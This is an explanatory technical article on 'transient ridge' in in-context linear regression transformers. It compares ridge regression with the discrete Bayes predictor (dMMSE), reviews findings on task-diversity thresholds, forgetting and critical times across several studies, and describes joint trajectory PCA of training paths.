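# Transient general solutions in in-context linear regression with a finite set of training tasks

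## The regression task and its two ideal predictors

In-context linear regression is a small, fully specified learning problem that researchers use to study how neural networks learn from examples in their input. A network receives a short list of input-output pairs that all follow one hidden linear rule, and predicts the output for the next input. In one version, the hidden rules, called tasks, come from a fixed, finite set. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this version to study when a network trained on a limited set of tasks can also solve new ones. This depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the network first comes close to ridge regression, a textbook method that works on any linear task, and later shifts toward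 a rule that fits only the training tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, called this transient ridge.

Linear regression suits such studies because researchers can compare a network's predictions with exact formulas for two ideal predictors. One is best when sequences come only from the training tasks, and the other when they may come from any task.

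### Transformers, training steps and in-context learning

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. In each layer of the transformers discussed here, a mechanism called attention carries information to each position from earlier ones, and a further computation then transforms each position separately. The output at a position therefore depends only on that position and the earlier ones. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what the layers compute. The main network of Carroll and colleagues has two layers and 2.65 million weights.

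Training starts from random weights. Each training step draws a batch of sequences, computes the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct outputs, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A full run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

In-context learning involves no training steps. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a language model whose input pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then ends with "chien". The model outputs "dog". Its weights don't change, so it must infer from the examples that the task is to translate from French. In the regression problem, the task is a linear function, which the network must infer from a few numerical pairs. Training shapes a procedure for learning from examples, and in-context learning is that procedure applied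 to one input. Transient ridge is a change in the procedure during training.

### How the data arise

Before training starts, the experimenter draws M task vectors t₁, …, t_M from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, which means that each of the D entries is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These M vectors then stay the same for the whole run. M is the task diversity. Every training sequence comes about in the same way:

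1. Pick one task t from the M, each with equal probability.
2. Draw K fresh inputs x₁, …, x_K from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions.
3. Draw K fresh noise values ε₁, …, ε_K from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².
4. Set y_k = t·x_k + ε_k for each k.

The network makes a prediction at every input, before the matching output appears. Its context for the k-th prediction is S_k = (x₁, y₁, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k), and its prediction f(S_k) should come close to y_k. One pass through a sequence therefore yields K predictions, the first with no examples to go on and the last with K − 1. The loss is the squared error averaged over positions and over the random draws:

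L(f) = E[ (1/K) Σ_k (f(S_k) − y_k)² ]

The average over positions includes predictions made from few examples and from many. Given enough examples, many regression methods produce nearly the same answer, so Carroll and colleagues regard the early predictions as the ones that show which method a network resembles. For the transformer's input, they encode each x as a vector of length D + 1 with a zero in the first slot, and each y as a vector of the same length with its value in the first slot and zeros elsewhere. The prediction for y_k is the first entry of the output at the position of x_k.

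Both groups mostly use D = 8 and K = 16. Raventós and colleagues set σ² to 0.25 and trained their standard network for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. Carroll and colleagues set σ² to 0.125 and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024, or about 154 million sequences. They also drew a single list of tasks and used the first M as the training set for each M, so every training set includes the task t₁, which can be used to compare networks.

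No sequence occurs twice during training. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) states that every step draws a fresh batch and that only the set of tasks is finite. With M = 64, a run of 154 million sequences contains about 2.4 million different sequences for each task. This rules out the familiar kind of overfitting, in which a network stores individual training examples, so anything a network memorizes in this setting must be tasks.

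Researchers then evaluate the network on fresh sequences, some from the M training tasks and others from tasks newly drawn from the Gaussian. The mean squared error on the sequences from new tasks is the loss on new tasks, which many papers call the out-of-distribution (OOD) loss.

### Both predictors as posterior means

Squared error has a convenient property. Fix a context S and consider some prediction a for the unknown output y. The expected error splits into two parts:

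E[(a − y)² | S] = (a − E[y | S])² + Var(y | S)

The variance does not depend on a, so the best prediction is the conditional mean E[y | S]. In the regression problem the noise averages to zero and the newest input x_k carries no information about the task. The conditional mean is therefore the average task, given the examples so far, applied to the new input:

E[y_k | S_k] = t̂_k · x_k, where t̂_k = E[t | x₁, y₁, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}]

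Computing t̂_k requires Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (how probable each task was before any examples) with a likelihood (how well each task fits the examples). Because the noise is Gaussian, the likelihood of a task t is proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − t·x_j)² / 2σ²), where j runs over the examples in the context. A task whose predictions are far from the observed outputs gets a tiny likelihood.

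Everything so far holds for any source of tasks. The two ideal predictors differ only in their priors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats them as one Bayesian rule, with a discrete prior in one case and a continuous prior in the other.

Take the discrete prior first, with probability 1/M on each training task. The equal prior probabilities cancel, and the posterior mean is a weighted average of the M tasks:

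t̂_k = Σ_m w_m t_m / Σ_m w_m, with w_m = exp( −Σ_j (y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ² )

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. With no examples in the context, all weights equal 1 and the estimate is the unweighted average of the training tasks. With M = 1, the estimate is t₁ whatever the context contains. The less noise there is, the more the weights favor the tasks that fit the examples best. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) points out that with zero noise, the average reduces to the one training task that fits best.

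Now put the Gaussian in place of the discrete prior. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖t‖²/2), where ‖t‖ is the length of t. Stack the example inputs as rows of a matrix X and the example outputs in a vector y. The posterior density is then proportional to

exp( −[ ‖y − Xt‖² + σ²‖t‖² ] / 2σ² )

The exponent is quadratic in t, so the posterior is itself a Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The posterior mean is thus the vector that minimizes ‖y − Xt‖² + σ²‖t‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

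t̂_k = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

which is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on the length of the estimate. The penalty equals σ² because the prior has variance 1. A larger prior variance τ² would lower it to σ²/τ². With no examples the estimate is zero.

The ridge formula does not use the M training tasks, so the same computation works for any linear task, while evaluating dMMSE requires all M task vectors. The ridge solution, or general solution, is network behavior that matches ridge regression, and the memorizing solution is behavior that matches dMMSE. These labels describe a network's outputs and don't specify how it computes them. Aswadi and colleagues caution that two quite different posteriors over tasks can have the same mean and so give the same point predictions. A network whose predictions match ridge therefore need not contain anything like a Gaussian prior.

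Transformers can reach the ridge solution. In earlier experiments, reported in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on unlimited tasks, drawing a new vector for every sequence, and found that the networks match ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty. This is unsurprising, because ridge regression minimizes the training loss when tasks are unlimited. The researchers varied the noise and the prior variance in eight dimensions, and in every case the penalty that best described the network was σ²/τ². At a ratio of 1/4, on contexts with fewer examples than dimensions, the mean squared gap per dimension between the network and the matching ridge predictor was 0.000033, compared with 0.0015 for ordinary least squares. They also proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out one step of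 an exact ridge regression algorithm that processes examples one at a time.

### Which predictor has the lower loss, and when they agree

With a finite set of tasks the minimum is dMMSE. The split of the squared error into two parts says exactly by how much any other predictor f falls short on the training distribution:

L(f) − L(dMMSE) = the mean squared difference between f's predictions and dMMSE's, on sequences from the training tasks

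The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only for a predictor that agrees with dMMSE on essentially every training sequence. For any finite M, ridge regression differs from dMMSE on a non-negligible fraction of training sequences, so its training loss is higher. On sequences whose tasks are drawn from the Gaussian, dMMSE has the higher loss.

For a fixed context, the difference between the dMMSE and ridge estimates goes to zero as the number of training tasks, M, grows. The numerator and denominator of the dMMSE formula are sums over M independent draws from the Gaussian, so by the law of large numbers, each sum divided by M converges to its expected value under the Gaussian. The ratio of these expected values is the ridge estimate. In the limit, training tasks and new tasks have the same distribution, so the same predictor is best for both.

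Getting close to this limit takes a very large number of training tasks, though, and that number rises quickly with the dimension D. Gaussian vectors in many dimensions lie close to a sphere, and the number of points needed to cover that sphere grows exponentially with D. Raventós and colleagues report that dMMSE still does significantly worse than ridge on new tasks in eight dimensions with nearly 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) training tasks. With 2²⁰ tasks (about a million), they found that the gap between the two predictors widens substantially as D goes from 8 to 32. Garg and colleagues calculated the error from using the best of many random vectors as a stand-in for a new task, in 20 dimensions without noise. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the error is about 0.5 with 10,000 random vectors and still about 0.2 with 32 million.

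Longer contexts also make the two predictors converge, but only if the sequence comes from a training task. If the true task is t, a candidate task t_m has an average squared error of σ² + ‖t_m − t‖² over many examples. When t is in the training set, it has the smallest average error, so the dMMSE weight on every other task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Ridge regression also converges to t, because the examples eventually outweigh the penalty.

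The two predictors converge on the correct task at very different speeds. In the setting of Carroll and colleagues, two independently drawn tasks lie at an average squared distance of 16, so one example shifts the log-odds between the right task and a typical wrong one by 16/(2 × 0.125) = 64 on average. A handful of examples is usually enough for dMMSE to identify the right task among hundreds. Ridge regression has no list of candidate tasks. Four examples provide information about only four of the eight directions, and ridge regression sets the task's remaining components to zero, so its estimate misses about half of the task's squared length. The two predictors therefore disagree mostly early in a sequence, especially when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

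For a task outside the training set, the two predictors do not end up agreeing. As the context grows, dMMSE converges to the training task with the smallest average error, putting more and more weight on it. This is the nearest training task, however far away it is. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) also describes memorization as a pull on the estimate toward the nearest training task.

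### An example in one dimension

Let D = 1, so that each task is a single number, and let the training set contain two tasks, +1 and −1. The noise level is σ² = 0.25, and the context holds one example, x = 1 and y = 0.6.

Task +1 would have given an output of 1 and misses by 0.4. Task −1 misses by 1.6. The dMMSE weights are

w₊ = exp(−0.16/0.5) ≈ 0.726 and w₋ = exp(−2.56/0.5) ≈ 0.006

and the estimate is (0.726 − 0.006)/(0.726 + 0.006) ≈ 0.98. Ridge regression gives 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48. The observation of 0.6 lies between these two answers. With only two possible tasks, an output of 0.6 is strong evidence for +1 plus some unlucky noise. With a Gaussian prior, 0.6 is itself a plausible task, and the formula merely shrinks it toward zero.

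On the training tasks, dMMSE is much more accurate than ridge. If the true task is +1 or −1 and the one example has x = 1, the squared error of the task estimate, averaged over the noise, is about 0.07 for dMMSE and 0.20 for ridge. With more examples from task +1, both estimates would converge to 1 and the difference in error would shrink to zero.

Now suppose the sequence comes from a new task, 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every input be 1 and let the outputs average exactly 0.4. Each example multiplies the odds of +1 over −1 by exp(3.2), or about 25, since 0.4 is closer to +1.

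| Examples in the context | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With more examples, the ridge regression estimate approaches 0.4 and the dMMSE estimate approaches +1. More data makes dMMSE worse here. The squared error of its task estimate approaches (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, while an estimate of zero, which ignores the examples, would have an error of 0.16.

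### Why a general solution is a puzzle

A sequence from the task 0.4 never occurs in training, so neither dMMSE's failure on it nor ridge regression's advantage affects the loss. Training therefore pushes the network only toward dMMSE. By the identity for the excess loss, a network that has reached the ridge solution has a training loss above the minimum by exactly its mean squared distance from dMMSE on the training sequences. A network that fully minimized its loss could not solve new tasks, except to the extent that M is large enough for dMMSE itself to resemble ridge.

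But general solutions also appear with finite task sets. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from 10,000 distinct vectors in 20 dimensions. On a new task, the best of these training vectors would give an error of about 0.5. With 40 examples in the context, the network's error on new tasks was similar to that of a network trained on unlimited tasks, which was below 0.001. The training vectors do not cover the space of tasks densely enough to explain this result.

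Turnbull and Simon call this kind of generalization "rather paradoxical" and see the same paradox in diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. The exact optimum of a diffusion model's training objective can only reproduce training data, so the model can produce something new only by falling short of that optimum. But a model can fall short in many ways, most of which would be useless on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ask why a network that underfits should learn the one underfitting solution that captures the true source of the tasks. They also ask why it learns that solution first, when the memorizing solution has lower loss, is available from the start and, for intermediate M, eventually replaces it.

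## How performance on new tasks rises and falls during training

The earliest evidence came mostly from networks measured at the end of training. Raventós and colleagues trained one network for each value of M, measured how close its predictions were to ridge and to dMMSE, and repeated the series with more training. Their standard network has eight layers and an embedding size of 128, which is the length of the vector passed between layers at each position. A smaller network has four layers and an embedding size of 64.

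The distance between two sets of predictions is their mean squared difference divided by D, computed both on sequences from the training tasks and on sequences from new tasks. On new tasks, the distance to ridge equals the network's loss minus ridge's loss, apart from the division by D. This follows from the same split of the squared error that gave the excess loss on the training tasks. The network's loss on new tasks therefore falls exactly when its predictions on those tasks move closer to ridge's, and the loss and the distance reach their minimum at the same step.

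### More training has opposite effects below and above a threshold

After the standard run of 500,000 steps, networks trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like dMMSE. Networks trained on more tasks behaved less like dMMSE and more like ridge, and they did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

To test whether these networks still memorize the training tasks, only imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues compared them with a blurred version of dMMSE. They replaced each training task in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud around it, and chose the width that gives the lowest loss on new tasks. From 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks upward, the trained networks beat even this estimator, so imprecise memory alone does not explain how well they do.

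Another test used new tasks on a path between two training tasks, with each task vector rescaled to the average length of the two endpoints. The middle of the path is usually far from any training task. There, a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than dMMSE. A network trained on 1,024 tasks beat dMMSE but not ridge, and one trained on 2¹⁵ (32,768) did as well as ridge.

To test the effect of more training, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of steps at 500,000 and raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, so that the networks trained on two and four times as many sequences from the same tasks. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, networks trained on more sequences were further from ridge, on both training tasks and new tasks. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, they were closer to ridge on both. The second result is unexpected because dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss for every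 M, so more training should move every network toward dMMSE and away from ridge.

This reversal defines the researchers' task diversity threshold. If Δ(M, n) is the distance to ridge on new tasks after training on n sequences drawn from M tasks, then Δ(M, 2n) is larger than Δ(M, n) below the threshold and smaller above it. For the standard network, the two curves cross between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or between about 16,000 and 33,000. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same crossing point. The researchers also trained networks on the same total of 128 million sequences, using 250,000 steps with batches of 512, 500,000 steps with batches of 256, or a million steps with batches of 128. These networks were equally far from the two ideal predictors at every M, so over this range the effect of more training depends on the number of sequences and not on how they are divided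 into steps.

Raventós and colleagues infer from the opposite trends on the two sides that, with unlimited training, the gradual change from dMMSE to ridge as M grows would become an abrupt phase transition. They extrapolate this from a fourfold range of training data in the standard network.

The threshold does not depend on the task vectors being Gaussian. It again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ when their entries came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Ridge regression is not the best predictor for new Laplace tasks, so the benchmark was a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks.

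The threshold rises with the dimension D. For D = 8, 16 and 32, the researchers trained a larger network, with 12 layers and an embedding size of 256, on sequences with twice as many examples as dimensions. They raised the noise variance with D to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so doubling the dimension about doubled the number of tasks required. Three approximate values are too few to establish the exact law, but this growth is far slower than the exponential growth needed to cover the space of tasks. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network stayed about equally close to ridge at all three values of D, whereas dMMSE did not.

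### The step of closest approach to ridge

A network that ends up far from ridge may have been closer to it earlier in training. To find out, Raventós and colleagues tracked their smaller network during training. This network has a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² (2,048 and 4,096) tasks. Below the threshold, the distance to ridge typically fell to a minimum at some step t\*, then rose as the network approached dMMSE, a pattern called transient ridge. Above the threshold, the distance fell throughout the run.

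A steady fall could mean that t\* lies beyond the end of training. The researchers therefore extended the runs from 500,000 steps to two million, with batches of 512, or about a billion sequences in total. The threshold did not change, and networks above it still followed nearly the same curve as a network trained on unlimited tasks and finished about as close to ridge.

For M up to 2¹⁰, the step of closest approach followed a power law:

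t\* ∝ M^0.47

Quadrupling the number of tasks thus makes the minimum come 4^0.47, or about 1.9, times as late. The law did not hold above 2¹⁰ tasks. It predicts that the minimum for 2¹¹ tasks comes only 1.4 times as late as for 2¹⁰, but the distance to ridge was still falling when the run with 2¹¹ tasks ended. The paper records this as "t\* = 2M", where M means million, not the number of tasks. The run lasted two million steps, so this figure is only a lower bound on the time of any later minimum.

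Raventós and colleagues take the break as a sign that training proceeds differently on the two sides of the threshold, not just more slowly above it. However, the break comes just after 2¹⁰ tasks, somewhat below the threshold they found by comparing different amounts of training. Their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell, reaching zero at the end of the run. The last several hundred thousand steps could therefore change the network only a little, and a shift that would otherwise have come late in training might not have occurred. Raventós and colleagues name the finite runs and the declining learning rate as caveats.

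It is also unclear which curve the exponent describes. The text defines t\* by the distance to ridge on new tasks, so t\* is the same as the critical time, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks. But the symbols in the figure's caption denote the distance on training tasks. The two distances tend to move together, but their minima can fall on different steps.

### Forgetting within a single run

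Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, gave the fall and rise a closer look and named it forgetting. For linear regression they copied the setup of Raventós and colleagues, including the eight-layer network and the length of the run. They trained a network for every power of two from 2 to 2²⁰ tasks and tracked its loss on training tasks and on new tasks. The networks fell into four groups:

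- With 2 to 8 tasks, the loss on new tasks never improved on its starting value, and the finished network agreed with dMMSE.
- With 16 to 64 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. Even at its lowest, it was higher than the loss on the training tasks. The finished network agreed with dMMSE.
- With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell until it equaled the loss on the training tasks and matched that of ridge. Then it rose. At the end of the run it lay between the losses of ridge and dMMSE.
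- With 4,096 tasks or more, the losses on new tasks and training tasks stayed equal throughout, and the network remained at ridge.

The paper's main text lists the networks trained on 16 to 64 tasks as showing no forgetting, but the appendix lists them as showing some. Their curves do rise after a minimum, as the appendix describes, so these networks are best regarded as partial cases of forgetting that never fully reached ridge.

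A network could match ridge's average loss by coincidence, doing better than ridge with few examples and worse with many. Panwar and colleagues checked the network trained on 256 tasks at each context length separately. At its minimum loss, it agreed with ridge at every length. They also recovered the task vector that a network implicitly uses by giving it many test inputs after the same context and solving for the linear rule that links these inputs to its predictions. This vector can be compared directly with the estimates t̂ of ridge and dMMSE.

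The term "forgetting" only partly fits the runs with 128 to 2,048 tasks, because by the end of training these networks had moved away from ridge but had not reached dMMSE. The experiment shows that the ridge solution is temporary at these values of M, but not whether the networks would have fully memorized the training tasks with more training.

With 128 tasks, Panwar and colleagues found that the loss on new tasks rose at every learning rate they tried, with and without a schedule, though the size of the rise varied. The rise also occurred in networks of several sizes, at all values of M from 16 to 2,048. Above 128 tasks, larger networks ended with a higher loss on new tasks, but with fewer tasks there was no clear trend with size. With 128 tasks in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions, the rise was larger in higher dimensions, as expected, since the gap between the two ideal predictors also widens with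 dimension.

The pattern also appears in classification. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data in which a network could find the right label either from examples in the context or from associations stored in its weights. The networks first learned to use the context and later switched to the stored associations, while their training loss kept falling.

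### Critical times in a two-layer network

Carroll and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with their two-layer network, which is much wider, with an embedding size of 512. They trained it with 23 values of M between 1 and 2¹⁵, and on unlimited tasks. Many of the values lie between powers of two, which makes the boundaries easier to locate. All runs started from the same random weights. They measured the loss on new tasks at about 2,200 points in each run, using a fixed set of 512 sequences.

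With M from 16 to 128, the networks showed the full transient ridge pattern. Their loss on new tasks fell toward the level of ridge and then rose to the level of dMMSE. Unlike the networks of Panwar and colleagues, these completed the shift and ended up behaving approximately like dMMSE. With 6 or 8 tasks, the loss fell only part of the way toward ridge before it rose. With 182 or 256 tasks, it fell to the level of ridge and then rose part of the way, leaving the finished networks between the two predictors. Their training loss was still falling very slowly when the run stopped. With 362 tasks or more, the finished networks behaved like ridge. Where the loss fell and then rose, the outputs on training sequences also moved toward ridge and then toward dMMSE, as joint trajectory PCA shows.

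For each M, the critical time marks the lowest point of the loss on new tasks, after some smoothing of the curve:

| Number of tasks M | Critical time (steps) | Loss on new tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | rises to the level of dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | rises to the level of dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | rises to the level of dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | rises to the level of dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | rises to the level of dMMSE |
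| 256 | 29,700 | rises part of the way |
| 512 | 34,400 | stays near the level of ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | stays near the level of ridge |

The values for 512 and 1,024 tasks show that a critical time does not always mark a shift. Every curve has a lowest point, and in a run that stays near ridge, a slight fluctuation can determine where that point is. The critical time marks when the network begins to lose its general solution only if the curve then rises substantially.

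Over the range with full transience, the critical time increases with M, but it doesn't follow a single power law. From 16 to 128 tasks it grows 5.7-fold, which would correspond to an exponent of 0.84. It increases by less than a third between 16 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples between 46 and 64. Carroll and colleagues note that the trend differs between ranges of M. They report one run for each value of M with this network, so the table doesn't show how much the critical time would vary between repetitions.

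The steps in this table also differ in size, because Carroll and colleagues increased the learning rate from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then held it constant. This gradual increase, called warmup, is common because large early steps can make training unstable. Every critical time in the range of transient ridge falls during warmup. The learning rate was about 0.00015 at step 2,570 and about 0.00088 at step 14,700, nearly six times as high.

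One can measure training by the sum of the learning rates so far instead of by steps. During a linear warmup, this sum grows with the square of the number of steps. By this measure, the critical time for 128 tasks is 33 times as late as for 16 tasks, and the exponent is about 1.7 instead of 0.84. Neither measure is the correct one, but an exponent for the growth of the critical time with M means little without the learning rate schedule. This also applies to the exponent of 0.47 from Raventós and colleagues, whose learning rate changed throughout the run too.

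### A map of relative distance to the two predictors

The loss on new tasks shows how far a network is from ridge, but not whether it is moving toward dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore combined the distances to both predictors in one number. With d for distance and f for the network, the relative distance is

d_rel = ½ · [ 1 + ( d(f, ridge) − d(f, dMMSE) ) / d(ridge, dMMSE) ]

The relative distance is 0 when the network's predictions match ridge, 1 when they match dMMSE, and ½ when they are equally far from both. If d is the mean squared difference, each set of predictions can be treated as a point in space, and the relative distance is the position of the point nearest to the network on the straight line from ridge to dMMSE. A network can be far off this line and still get a moderate value. A network that always predicts zero, as regression transformers may do early in training, is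 near neither predictor, so the relative distance needs to be read together with the two separate distances.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small regression networks, with an embedding size of 64, for 100,000 steps. Each batch had 128 sequences, so they used about a tenth as much training data as the other groups. The learning rate stayed constant after a warmup of 5,000 steps. In each series they used 11 values of M, from 4 to 4,096, and they repeated the series with different dimensions, sequence lengths and layer widths.

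Each series gives a map with training steps on one axis, M on the other, and relative distance shown by color. With few tasks, networks are close to dMMSE, the memorizing solution, for nearly the whole run, and with many tasks they are closer to ridge, the general solution. At intermediate M, the general solution is transient, as a network starts closer to ridge and becomes closer to dMMSE as training continues. Increasing M at a fixed step has the opposite effect, moving networks from the memorizing solution toward the general one.

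The maps also led to a disagreement about large M. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks kept their low loss on new tasks for all 100,000 steps. Their distance to ridge kept shrinking, as Raventós and colleagues had reported for networks above the threshold, but their distance to dMMSE shrank faster, so the relative distance rose. Wurgaft and colleagues present this as refuting the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution.

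Both distances can shrink at once because a network in training is usually off the line between the two predictors. For example, if ridge is at (0, 0) and dMMSE is at (1, 0), a network that moves from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.1) reduces its distance to ridge from 0.51 to 0.32 and its distance to dMMSE from 1.03 to 0.71. Its position along the line also moves toward dMMSE, from 0.1 to 0.3.

The measurements of the two groups are therefore compatible. Raventós and colleagues are right that more training can bring a network closer to ridge, but the network may still be drifting toward dMMSE as measured by relative distance. Wurgaft and colleagues did not train long enough to determine whether this drift would eventually raise the loss on new tasks. They consider such a rise likely at every M they examined, though possibly only after very long training.

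### The lowest loss and the halfway crossing are different events

Wurgaft and colleagues date the shift by the step at which the relative distance passes ½, after which the network is closer to dMMSE than to ridge. The critical time is the step at which the loss on new tasks is lowest, when the network has only begun to leave the ridge solution. Reaching dMMSE can take much longer. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on 256 tasks had its lowest loss on new tasks at step 29,700 and had still not reached dMMSE 120,000 steps later.

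The two times can also grow with M at very different rates. A network's distance to ridge falls at first because the network is still learning regression, and rises later because it moves toward dMMSE. The minimum comes when these two effects balance, so it depends partly on how fast the network learns regression. The halfway crossing depends much more directly on how fast the network moves toward dMMSE.

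A simple model makes the difference concrete. Let ridge and dMMSE be a distance of 1 apart, and suppose that a network moves from one to the other at a constant speed, so that it has covered the fraction t/T of the way at time t. Suppose it also has an error unrelated to this movement, with a squared size of e^(−t), which shrinks as it learns. Its squared distance to ridge is then

(t/T)² + e^(−t)

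For T = 10, this is lowest at t ≈ 2.9, and the network is halfway through the shift at t = 5. For T = 100, the minimum is at t ≈ 6.6 and the halfway point is at t = 50. Making the shift ten times slower delays the halfway point tenfold but the minimum only 2.3-fold.

Raventós and colleagues found that the step of closest approach grows roughly with the square root of M, while Wurgaft and colleagues report that the time of the halfway crossing grows faster than M, consistent with a formula they had fitted to their networks. These results can both be true despite seeming to conflict, because the first concerns the start of the departure and the second concerns its midpoint.

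The experiments differ in other ways too. The evidence for the crossing time comes mainly from a related problem, in which a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. To observe the crossing, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, lowering the learning rate during each run. They also compute the relative distance on sequences from the training tasks, whereas the critical time refers to new tasks.

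### Why the measured thresholds differ

In eight dimensions, the reported boundary between networks that leave ridge and networks that stay near it ranges from about 300 tasks to more than 16,000:

| Experiment | Layers, embedding size | Noise variance σ² | Sequences per run | Boundary in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, standard network | 8, 128 | 0.25 | 128 to 512 million | 16,384 to 32,768 |
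| Raventós and colleagues, smaller network | 4, 64 | 0.25 | 128 million to 1 billion | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Panwar and colleagues | 8, 128 | 0.25 | 128 million | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2, 512 | 0.125 | 154 million | 256 to 362 |

The reported boundaries differ partly because the papers define the boundary differently. Panwar and colleagues used the same network and kind of data as Raventós and colleagues did in their standard experiment, yet found a boundary about eight times lower. Panwar and colleagues looked for a visible rise in the loss within one run, while Raventós and colleagues compared finished networks after different amounts of training to see which were closer to ridge. This comparison can detect a small movement away from ridge that would hardly show in the loss curve of a single run. A network trained on 8,192 tasks can therefore show no forgetting by the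 test Panwar and colleagues used and still fall below the threshold Raventós and colleagues found.

Carroll and colleagues judged the threshold by the behavior of the finished networks, which is closer to the method of Panwar and colleagues. The two thresholds still differ by about a factor of ten, and this difference must come from the networks, the data or the training. Carroll and colleagues used half the noise variance, larger batches, fewer steps and a learning rate that did not decline. The total number of sequences was similar, so the amount of data is an unlikely cause. None of these experiments located the threshold while changing only the noise or only the schedule, so they don't show how much each contributes to the remaining difference.

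Network size has some influence on the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more layers or a larger embedding raised the threshold of their smaller network, while a larger embedding made no difference to their standard one. Carroll and colleagues saw the threshold rise slightly with size across four two-layer networks. But the number of weights cannot explain the differences between the papers. Carroll and colleagues' network has by far the lowest threshold, although it has 2.65 million weights, compared with an estimated total of roughly 1.6 million for Raventós and colleagues' standard network.

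## The path of training in the space of predictions

Loss curves and relative distance measure a network against benchmarks that the researcher chose in advance. Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions directly. Each network's predictions for the same set of inputs form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per prediction. This point moves during training, so each run traces a path.

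The space has thousands of dimensions, so the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce data to a few directions. Each component is the direction along which the data vary most, among those at right angles to all earlier components. Applying PCA to the paths of many networks at once is called joint trajectory PCA. Molecular biologists first used PCA on paths to study how proteins move, and neuroscientists extended it to several paths at once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applied a related analysis to language models, using their losses at individual positions. The models' paths change direction during the same stretch of training in which in-context learning abruptly improves, except in a model with only one layer.

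### From 24 training runs to one plot

The comparison needs inputs that belong to the training data of every network. For these, Carroll and colleagues used t₁, the task that all their training sets share, which they call the root task. They drew 512 sequences from it and kept them fixed. With 16 predictions per sequence, each network is a point with 8,192 coordinates. The squared distance between two points, divided by 8,192, is the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions. The analysis then has five steps:

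1. Record the 8,192 predictions as one row at each of 2,203 checkpoints in a run.
2. Stack the rows of all 24 networks, 23 with a finite M and one with unlimited tasks. This gives a matrix with 52,872 rows.
3. Subtract its mean from each column.
4. Decompose the resulting matrix as F = UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, and the squared entries on the diagonal of Λ are proportional to the variance along each one.
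5. Multiply every row by the first two columns of V, which gives each checkpoint two coordinates in a plot.

Carroll and colleagues then computed the predictions of ridge and dMMSE on the same sequences and plotted them using the same two columns of V. The ideal predictors were not among the rows, so they did not affect the axes. Ridge is a single point, while dMMSE has a different point for each M, because its predictions depend on which tasks besides t₁ are in the training set.

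All the evidence in the plot comes from this one task, which supplies less than 1% of the training data when M is 128. However, t₁ was drawn at random like the others, so there is no obvious reason for it to be unusual.

### Where the paths lead

The first two components explain 27.5% of the variance. The first closely follows each network's loss on the root task, so it mostly reflects how far learning has progressed. The second separates dMMSE from ridge, so the difference between these two ideal predictors is one of the main ways the networks' outputs vary.

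All paths start at the same point because all networks started from the same weights. When M is small, the path leads directly to dMMSE. As M increases, the path bends further toward ridge before it turns to dMMSE. For networks that still behave like ridge at the end of training, the path leads directly to ridge and stays there. When a path bends toward ridge before going to dMMSE, its second component turns at the critical time, and this turn is easier to see than the minimum in the loss on new tasks.

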